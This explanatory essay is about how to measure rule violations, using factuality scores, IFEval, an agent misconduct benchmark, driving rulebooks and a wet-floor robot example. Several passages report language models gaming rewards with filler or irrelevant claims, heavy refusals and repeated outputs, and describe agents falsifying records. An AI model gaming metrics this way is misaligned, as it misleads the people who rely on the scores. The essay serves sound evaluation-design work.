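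To find out how much this could raise a score, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, deliberately trained models to write uninformative or repetitive biographies. They also built a filter, Core, to remove the advantage. For the language model Mistral-7B, the shares of supported claims were:

| Type of biography | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
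| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |

Even GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82.2% with uninformative biographies. With Core, it scored 0.68%.

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues took normal biographies and made each supported claim false with probability one half. They then appended sentences from the models trained to write filler. With enough filler, the corrupted biographies had higher FActScores than the originals, though not when Core filtered the claims.

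Core works between the splitting and the checking. It first gives each claim c a weight based on how surprising the claim would be to somebody who knows only obvious facts about the subject, for example that the person exists and breathes:

weight of c = −log(probability of c given the obvious facts).

A claim that is almost certain has a weight near zero. Core then chooses the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another, so a claim and its paraphrase count only once. For example, Core leaves out "Michael Collins was a pilot" if the set already includes the claim that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11. Core also discards claims that follow from the obvious facts, and it limits how many of the chosen claims can misstate the original text. FActScore then checks only the chosen claims.

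Jiang and colleagues trained their models to write filler, so their experiment shows only that the score can be exploited. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) comes closer to showing an exploit that arose on its own during training. A model rewarded only for the share of supported claims raised that share by 24.7 percentage points, but its answers won 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. The paper suggests that some of the facts may have become less relevant. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in the share of supported claims.

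In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a model with this method. The main part of its reward is S/(1 + T), where T is the number of claims and S is the number supported. If half the claims are supported, the reward rises from 5/11 (0.45) for ten claims to 20/41 (0.49) for 40. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one version of the retrained model replied that it had no information about him and described garden designers in general. This response scored 0.93 for factuality.

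About 36% of the retrained model's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. The reward may not have caused them, because the original model wrote such claims too. A relevance filter removed an average of 1.4 supported claims per biography from the original model's output and 1.1 from the retrained model's. The retraining also used only about a tenth of the original budget, so a full run might behave differently.

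For all the methods that gave long answers, the filter lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 points. That drop probably overstates the problem, because human checkers agreed with the filter on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

A score can also rise because the denominator shrinks. Amatya and colleagues tested a model trained with another method, KnowRL, on 500 factual questions, using an accuracy score that leaves out refusals. Accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71% even though correct answers fell from nine to two, because the model refused 93% of the questions, up from 10% before training. Wrong answers fell from 440 to 33, which the accuracy score doesn't show either. That is a real improvement if a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal.

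Rewarding coverage encourages a model to write too much. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to criticise answers the way people do. At first, the model was rewarded for the share of the human criticisms it reproduced, and it produced far too many criticisms. A score that balanced coverage against accuracy worked for longer, but eventually the model repeated identical criticisms. The researchers then had the program that compared the criticisms check for repetition first.

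Later factuality scores haven't solved the problem. VeriScore, which Amatya and colleagues used, still gives credit for repeated claims. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes scores that account for each claim's importance. Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing the number of claims and the refusal rate alongside any score, which would at least let readers see a change in the denominator.

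### Following instructions or whole prompts

The choice of unit affects a model's score on a test, even though the model can't change the number of instructions. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts. Each prompt contains one or more instructions that a program can check, such as "write at least 25 sentences" or a ban on commas. Instruction-level accuracy is the percentage of instructions the model follows, and prompt-level accuracy is the percentage of prompts in which it follows every instruction.

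Suppose a test has 100 prompts with three instructions each, and a model fails 30 of the 300 instructions. Its instruction-level accuracy is 90%. If the failures are in 30 different prompts, its prompt-level accuracy is 70%, but if they are all in ten prompts, its prompt-level accuracy is also 90%.

Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the instructions and 76.89% of the prompts. The test has 834 instructions, so GPT-4 failed 137 of them. These failures were spread over 125 prompts, and almost all of those prompts had only one failure.

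An improvement can also differ in size between the two accuracies. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) compares ways of training a model to predict several tokens at once. Its own method beat ordinary training by 0.96 points on instructions and 2.22 points on prompts, or eight more instructions and 12 more prompts. Correcting eight failures can complete at most eight prompts, so the remaining failures must also have become more concentrated in the same prompts. With only one evaluation of each method, this could easily be chance.

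Prompt-level accuracy makes sense when one mistake ruins the answer, for example when another program can read the output only in a particular format. Instruction-level accuracy suits a list of separate requests that are each useful alone. As a training reward, prompt-level accuracy would not reward a model for following the other instructions in a prompt once it had failed one, just as the delivery robot, penalized only once per run, received no further penalty for a second puddle. This exploit is only a possibility here, since none of these IFEval results show a model using it.

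### Agents that break a rule repeatedly

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, often measure the share of runs or scenarios in which the agent broke a rule. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports results for 12 models on ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios with two versions each. Each run receives severity scores from 0 to 5, and the "misalignment rate" is the percentage of runs with a median score of at least 3.

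Every run therefore counts as at most one violation. Suppose one agent falsifies one record in each of ten of the 40 scenarios, and another falsifies 200 records in each of eight. If every falsification is serious enough to meet the threshold, the first agent has a rate of 25% and the second has 20%. The second agent looks safer, although it falsified 1,600 records and the first falsified ten. The rate also doesn't distinguish an agent that corrects its mistake within a minute from one that continues for hours.

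ODCV-Bench also publishes the average severity, which can give a different ranking. Over 24 runs, a scenario with an AI education assistant had a misalignment rate of 83.3% and an average severity of 2.58. One with a healthcare administrator, also run 24 times, had a lower rate, 79.2%, but a higher average severity, 3.25. If the average uses the same scores as the rate, nearly all of the 20 failing runs in the education scenario must have scored about 3, while the 19 in the healthcare scenario averaged at least 3.3. Severity can't fully replace a count, however, because a run that already scores 5 can't score higher when the agent repeats the breach.

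Longer tasks also raise the rate, as longer episodes did for the delivery robot. An agent with a 2% chance of breaking a rule in each hour of work will break it at least once in 2% of one-hour scenarios and about 33% of 20-hour ones.

The published ODCV-Bench rates measure how agents behaved in a test and are not evidence that any agent learned to exploit the rate. An agent could learn to do so if a developer trained it to lower its rate, because once it had reached the threshold for a violation in a scenario, further misconduct there would not raise the rate. Choosing between finished models by their rates is less risky, but it could still favour a model that breaks rules in fewer scenarios and does far more harm in each.

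## Choosing a measure and testing it before use

A developer can find many of these exploits with a small example and a spreadsheet, before a planner or a model ever runs on the count. The work goes in this order:

1. State the harm that the rule guards against.
2. Decide whether that harm grows with time, with the number of occurrences or with the number of people affected.
3. Fix the unit, the boundary rule and the scoring formula in writing.
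4. Test the measure on small examples, then let an optimiser work against it.
5. Keep a second measure that nobody optimises.

### From the harm to a written definition

The rule "keep off wet floor" can protect against three harms from a robot. Damage to its motor grows with the time it spends on the wet floor, the risk of people slipping grows with the number of tracks it leaves, and the harm from splashing grows with the number of people it passes while in the water. A building manager who worries about all three needs a separate measure for each.

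For the motor, the written definition could be:

> A breach begins when the first wheel touches wet floor and ends when the last wheel leaves it. Its size is its duration in seconds. The total is the sum of the exact durations, rounded only after they are added. It carries over from one delivery to the next until somebody services the motor. The penalty is 1 point per second.

This definition doesn't need a merging window, because a sensor that wrongly reads "dry" for a tenth of a second takes only a tenth of a second off the total. It would need a boundary rule for the tracks, to set how far the robot must roll on dry floor before it has left a new track.

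### Measures of size

Designers of driving software often measure how badly a car broke a rule instead of counting violations. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that the self-driving car company nuTonomy used. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a number, with 0 for full compliance and larger numbers for worse violations. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between them. No outcome is ruled out completely, because a car in trouble may have only bad options and must still pick the least bad one.

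They give three ways to score violations of a 45 km/h speed limit. The first, which they call not very useful in practice, is 1 if the car ever exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. The second is the time the car spends above the limit. The third multiplies that time by the amount by which the car's top speed exceeds the limit. Suppose one car drives at 50 km/h for ten seconds and another at 75 km/h for four. Both score 1 on the first measure. The slower car is worse on the second, by 10 to 4, but the faster car is worse on the third, by 120 to 50.

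The third version's weakness is that it applies the top speed to the whole time above the limit. A car that drives at 46 km/h for 59 seconds and at 75 km/h for one second scores 60 × 30 = 1,800. A car that drives at 75 km/h for the whole minute also scores 1,800, so slowing to 46 after the first second at that speed would not lower its score. Adding up the excess second by second gives 89 in the first case and 1,800 in the second case.

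For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the violation by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Braking then reduces the violation even when the car can't avoid the collision.

### Why the worst moment isn't enough

Robustness, the measure built into signal temporal logic, is a number of this kind. The starting point is a quantity p that is zero or more when the car complies. For a limit of 45 km/h, p is 45 minus the speed, so it is 5 at 40 km/h and −5 at 50 km/h. The logic then builds up the robustness of longer rules:

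- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over time.
- "Eventually" takes the largest value over time.

The robustness of "always keep to the limit" is therefore the lowest value of p. A speed of 75 km/h gives −30 whether it lasts one second or one minute.

Halder and Althoff (2022), in *Minimum-Violation Velocity Planning with Temporal Logic Constraints*, ran into this problem with a planner for a driverless shuttle. The shuttle follows a fixed path, so the planner chooses only its speed, under 32 ranked rules. They compare two speed profiles that exceed the limit by the same amount. One returns to a legal speed and the other doesn't, but standard robustness gives both the same value. They therefore redefine "always" to add up the violation over time:

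size = Σ max(0, −p(k)) · Δt,

where p(k) is the margin at step k and Δt is the length of a step. One second at 75 km/h now scores 30 and a minute scores 1,800. The factor Δt keeps the total nearly the same when the planner uses shorter steps, and splitting the minute into several stretches doesn't change it either.

### Adding depth and duration

Halder's later paper with Kiltz and others, from April 2026, combines the two differently. The measure is called space-left-time robustness, where "space" is the depth of the violation and "left-time" is how long it will continue. For a step k at which the car is in breach, Halder and colleagues look ahead through the rest of the unbroken breach and take

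score at step k = the maximum over τ of (w · τ/K + depth at step k + τ).

Here τ is the number of steps ahead, K is the number of steps in the planning horizon, and w is a weight. A small w makes the planner keep violations shallow, and a large w makes it keep them short. "Always" then picks the step with the worst score.

In their driving experiments, K and w are both 15 and a step lasts 0.2 seconds. For the lane-keeping rule, which they measure in metres, each further step out of the lane therefore adds as much to the score as another metre of depth. A car that is half a metre out for ten steps scores 9 + 0.5 = 9.5, and one that is two metres out for a single step scores 2.

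The formula has two consequences. First, depth counts for more late in a breach. Suppose a car is half a metre out of its lane for nine steps and two metres out for one. If the deep step comes first, the score is 9.5, and if it comes last, the score is 11. Second, only the worst unbroken breach counts. If the car that was half a metre out for ten steps returns to its lane for the sixth step, its longest breach is five steps and its score falls from 9.5 to 4.5. The planner looks only three seconds ahead, which leaves little time for the car to leave and re-enter its lane repeatedly, but this would be a bigger problem when scoring a whole journey.

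Halder and colleagues tested whether the measure separates different manoeuvres. They drew 21 trajectories around the broken-down vehicle and scored them at two moments. At the second moment, 11 trajectories that turned back towards the lane by different amounts had the same score under standard robustness. A measure that used only time separated only the three that brought the car completely back into its lane. Space-left-time robustness separated the trajectories well, but so did two existing measures that average the violation over time.

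They then tested the planner at a simulated intersection with an ambulance approaching from behind. With the time-only measure, the car left the road to make way and did not return. With every other measure they show, including space-left-time robustness, it moved aside and then returned to its lane.

The extra computation is small. Over 1,750 scenarios, scoring one trajectory on the lane rule took an average of 1.64 microseconds, compared with 0.87 for standard robustness. The planner's total time per decision rose from 355 to 377 milliseconds, or about 6%. It was 356 milliseconds with one of the averaging measures that also separated the trajectories.

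They object that averaging across two rules can hide how badly the car broke one of them. If one half of an "and" has a value of −100 and the other half 0.1, the average is about −50. This is a good reason not to average across rules, but it doesn't apply to Halder and Althoff's sum, which adds only over time and still takes the smaller value for "and". So the experiments support using depth and duration together, but they give little reason to prefer space-left-time robustness to a plain sum.

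### Several road users

When a rule protects many people, the designer also has to combine their individual scores. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) does this in three stages. It scores the violation for one road user at one moment, then for that road user over the whole run, and then for all road users together. The designer can use a maximum, a sum or an average at each stage.

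The measure for keeping clear of pedestrians is the square root of the average of all the pedestrians' worst-moment values. Suppose a car passes much too close to the only pedestrian present, with a worst-moment value of 0.64. The result is √0.64 = 0.8. If three other pedestrians are standing at a safe distance, the result falls to √(0.64/4) = 0.4, although the first pedestrian is in just as much danger. If there are ten pedestrians and the car passes all of them that closely, the result is 0.8, the same as for one pedestrian alone.

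The rule about staying in lane instead uses an average over time. If a run takes twice as long because of extra driving within the lane, its score falls by 29%.

This matters when a company compares different streets, or when the car can choose a busier route or a later finish. It doesn't affect a comparison of two plans for the same street with the same pedestrians and finishing time, because both plans have the same denominators. A sum over pedestrians would avoid the dilution and would rise when the car endangers more people.

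### Six tests on the wet floor

The next step is to take one run, change it in six ways and see how the measure responds. Run A had a five-second visit to the lift puddle, a four-second visit to the kitchen puddle and another three seconds in the lift puddle. The six changes are:

- Refine the time step, by recording the run every half second.
- Split a visit, by having the robot touch a dry tile three seconds into its five-second visit and then spend the other two seconds in the water.
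- Merge two visits, by having the robot spend its eight seconds in the lift puddle all at once.
- Prolong a visit, by having the robot stay in the water for five seconds instead of three the last time.
- Regroup the objects, by loading a map that shows the two puddles as one. (The wheel sensors still decide when the floor is wet.)
- Move a breach across an episode boundary, by resetting the software before the last visit and adding the scores of the two episodes.

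If the harm is wear on the motor, its size is the number of seconds spent in the wet. Only prolonging the visit changes that number, so a good measure should rise in that column and stay the same in the others.

| Measure | Run A | Finer step | Split | Merged | Prolonged | Regrouped | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet seconds (the size) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Wet time steps | 12 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
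| Visits | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Puddles entered | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Episodes with any wet floor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Longest visit, in seconds | 5 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Square of the wet seconds | 144 | 144 | 144 | 144 | 196 | 144 | 90 |

Counting time steps fails only the first test. Counting visits fails when the robot splits, merges or prolongs them. Counts of puddles and episodes aren't affected by the extra two seconds, and both change with the reset. The length of the longest visit, which is roughly what space-left-time robustness measures on an evenly wet floor, fails four of the six tests. Squaring the total fails only the reset test.

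The expected results are different if the harm is people slipping on tracks. The split should then raise the measure, because the robot leaves another track on the dry tile, and the merger should lower it. Prolonging a visit should not change it. The number of visits meets all three conditions, so it is the right measure. Because the expected results depend on the harm, the designer should derive them from it and write each one down before running the test.

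Published measures can fail these tests too. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 19 driving rules, most of which have a carefully designed score. But the score for lane keeping is the number of time steps the car spends outside the lane. The score for driving on the wrong side of the road is the sum of the car's area on that side at each step, without multiplying by the length of the step. Recording the same drive twice as often would roughly double both scores.

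The fifth test should cover rules as well as objects. For the robot whose walking-pace rule appeared in two hospital manuals, the designer would write the rule twice in different words and see whether the penalty doubles. If the measure has a denominator, the designer should also add an hour of harmless driving, or ten bystanders at a safe distance, and check that the score doesn't improve.

### Letting a planner optimise the measure

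The six tests cover only changes the designer has thought of, so the next test is to run a planner with the measure and check what it chooses. Suppose the robot has three routes for a delivery, and the planner adds 1 point per second of travel to each route's penalty for wet floor.

| Route | Travel time | Visits | Wet seconds | Score at 10 per visit | Score at 1 per wet second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
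| Dry detour | 75 s | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Two short crossings | 60 s | 2 | 8 | 80 | 68 |
| Along a flooded corridor | 62 s | 1 | 30 | 72 | 92 |

With no penalty, the planner takes the two short crossings because that route is the fastest. With a penalty of 10 per visit, it takes the flooded corridor instead. Visits fall from two to one, so the penalty would seem to be working to anyone who looked only at the count. But the second measure, wet seconds, rises from 8 to 30.

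The comparison needs a baseline, such as the plan the robot would choose without the penalty, and a second measure with different weaknesses. The pattern to look for is the optimised measure improving while the second gets worse. Counting wet time steps would also have shown the problem here, but counting puddles would not.

Xiao and colleagues propose a stricter version of this test for a single plan. They give the plan to an optimiser, which searches for one that breaks the rules less, and they reject the original if the search succeeds. In one scenario, a hand-drawn plan broke only the rule on minimum speed, with a score of 0.682. The optimiser found a plan that scored 0.539, so the hand-drawn plan failed. They concede that the test would also reject a plan over a tiny difference, and suggest a "provisional pass" for such cases.

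One result from Xiao and colleagues shows why a person should look at the optimal plan too. A car came up behind a parked vehicle, with two pedestrians nearby. The best plan under the ranked rules was to stop there, because this broke only the minimum speed rule, which had the lowest priority. Xiao and colleagues say that this might not be desirable. They then relaxed the lane rule by hand, and the car drove around the parked vehicle. The optimiser had worked correctly, and the fault lay in the priorities or the scores. CARLA's organisers had to fix much the same fault when competitors parked their cars.

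One short training run isn't enough to test a measure with a learning agent. Cheng and colleagues' language model trained stably for over 200 rounds before it began answering with "Thank you." A developer should train for at least as long as the real run will last and plot both measures throughout.

The second measure stays useful only while nobody uses it to select agents. If a team trains 20 versions of an agent and releases the one with the fewest wet seconds, it has optimised for that measure too. The team would then need a third measure, or a person to watch a random sample of runs.

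### Checking the measure against people's judgement

Tests like these show whether a measure follows the size that the designer chose, but not whether that size is right. The designer can check the choice itself by asking people which of two runs is worse.

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, did this for driving. They made 576 simulated drives through 92 traffic scenarios and showed videos of them in pairs to 65 people, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America. The viewers picked the drive in each pair that looked more reasonable. They gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs, and the researchers combined these into one verdict for each pair.

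The researchers compared the verdicts with 14 rules that experts had written without seeing the data. The rulebook couldn't rank 118 of the pairs, mostly because the two drives came too close to vehicles on different sides and it didn't prioritize left or right. On the rest, its rankings matched the crowd's 78.9% of the time, about five points below the median viewer's 84.1%.

A decision tree can settle the pairs that the rulebook leaves open. With the tree added, agreement with the viewers was 57% on the pairs that had divided them most evenly and 87% on those where they nearly all agreed. Much of the disagreement is therefore over pairs that also divided the viewers, but the rules still got roughly one clear case in eight wrong.

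Some of those cases suggested specific fixes. The threshold for keeping clear of pedestrians on the pavement seemed too strict, since all 14 viewers of one pair rejected a car that changed lanes to satisfy it. The data also suggested that a rule about yielding at crosswalks was missing.

Agreement with people isn't enough to validate a measure. A random forest trained on the verdicts reached 82.3% agreement, more than the rulebook did, but in one pair it rated hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle, whereas 29 of 34 viewers chose the opposite. The videos also didn't always show clearly whether a collision had happened, and viewers can hardly judge comfort or speed from a simulation.

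Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own rules and reached 80.9%. They then tried different definitions of the same rules. When they scored clearance from other vehicles by summing over time instead of taking the worst moment, only six preferences in the whole dataset changed. When they checked only whether the centre of the car was on the correct side of the road, 69 changed.

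The choice between a sum and a worst moment may matter more than it seems from the six, because nobody chose these drives to exploit either score. A planner that minimises the worst moment can stay close to another car for any length of time without raising its score, and drives made for another purpose may contain few examples of that. A designer who collects judgements should therefore include pairs made with the six tests, such as one long visit to wet floor and four short ones with the same total.

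Chang and colleagues also found a case where the score measured the wrong thing. When several pedestrians walked up close to the car, the rules favoured swerving to gain distance, but most viewers preferred the car to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the breach. A written definition may need to specify whose conduct counts as a violation.

### Disagreement about severity

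One objection to measuring size is that somebody has to choose the weights. They have to decide, for example, whether half a metre out of the lane for two seconds is worse than two metres for half a second. Halder and colleagues decided this with a weight of 15, but another engineer could reasonably have picked 5.

A count also involves a choice of weight, because it treats a one-second visit and a 20-second visit the same. That choice is less visible but just as open to dispute. We can also check how much the result depends on the weight. In the example with three routes, the route with two short crossings has the lowest total if a wet second counts as less than about 1.9 seconds of travel. Above that, the dry detour has the lowest total. The flooded corridor is both slower and wetter than the short crossings, so people who disagree about the weight can still agree to reject it.

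When people are unlikely to agree on weights, a designer can start with a physical unit that needs none, such as seconds, litres or joules. Other people can apply their own weights later, though the unit doesn't determine how the harm grows.

### When a count is good enough

Counts are easier to audit than severity measures. A building manager with a video of run A can count three visits and get the same answer as the robot's software. Checking the depth of the water or the force of a collision requires calibrated sensors. A count is also harder to dispute after an accident, when a company might want to revise its severity weights.

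This is a good reason to publish counts, but a weaker reason to optimise them. The robot can log the start, end, place and severity of every breach, so an auditor can compute any count from the log, including one the company didn't think of, while the planner uses a measure of size.

A count works well for rules where each occurrence does about the same harm however long it lasts, as with the tracks or the opening of a sterile room. For these rules, the number of occurrences measures the size of the violation. Counts also help engineers find out which rules a car can be made to break. Chang and colleagues' benchmark uses a weighted count for this purpose. Each broken rule adds 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules with lower priority, and a search program looks for traffic situations that make the total high.

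In near-accident scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, a simple rule-based driving program broke at least one rule in 99.3% of the samples, and a program trained by reinforcement learning did so in 96.5%. The two differed more in their weighted counts of broken rules, scaled from 0 to 1, which averaged 0.470 for the rule-based program and 0.252 for the trained one. The trained program therefore broke fewer rules or less important ones. Neither measure distinguishes a collision at walking pace from one at full speed, but the benchmark has separate scores for this, based on kinetic energy.

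### Several measures still need a ranking

A designer who keeps the measures separate has to decide what happens when they conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe two official driving handbooks in Singapore, one of which advises leaving a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, while the other forbids crossing a solid double white line. If a vehicle is parked in a narrow lane beside such a line, a car can't pass without breaking one rule or the other. Measuring the gap and the distance over the line precisely doesn't settle which matters more.

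Censi and colleagues allow a rulebook to leave such questions open. In their example, one route passes too close to an obstacle and another crosses the lane boundary. If neither rule has priority over the other, neither route is better, and the planner may take either. Adding a priority determines which route is better. Omitting the priority is convenient for details that nobody cares about, but it leaves the choice to whoever writes the planner.

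A strict ranking can also let a difference too small to matter decide between plans. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a plan with violations of 3.005 on one rule and 100 on the next ranks above a plan with 3.006 and 2. They therefore grade each rule's violations by interval, so that 3.005 and 3.006 will usually get the same grade and the second rule decides. The grades are then combined into one number, with the highest-ranked rule in the leading digits. Their method took 0.38 seconds per plan on average, whereas optimising one rule after another took 4.9 seconds and found no usable plan in about half of the scenarios.

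Intervals don't help when one plan obeys the higher rule and the other only just breaks it. In one pair of videos from Helou and colleagues, a car went slightly onto the wrong side of the road in the first and passed far too close to a vehicle on its right in the second. The rulebook ranked driving on the wrong side as the more serious violation, but all 14 viewers preferred the car that did so. Halder and colleagues' lowest interval for a violation starts immediately above zero, so with the same rule order, their method would also have ranked that car lower.

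Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of the higher rule when it is below a threshold learned from such judgements. The designer should apply that threshold once per run instead of once per breach, as with the allowance for brief contact with water.
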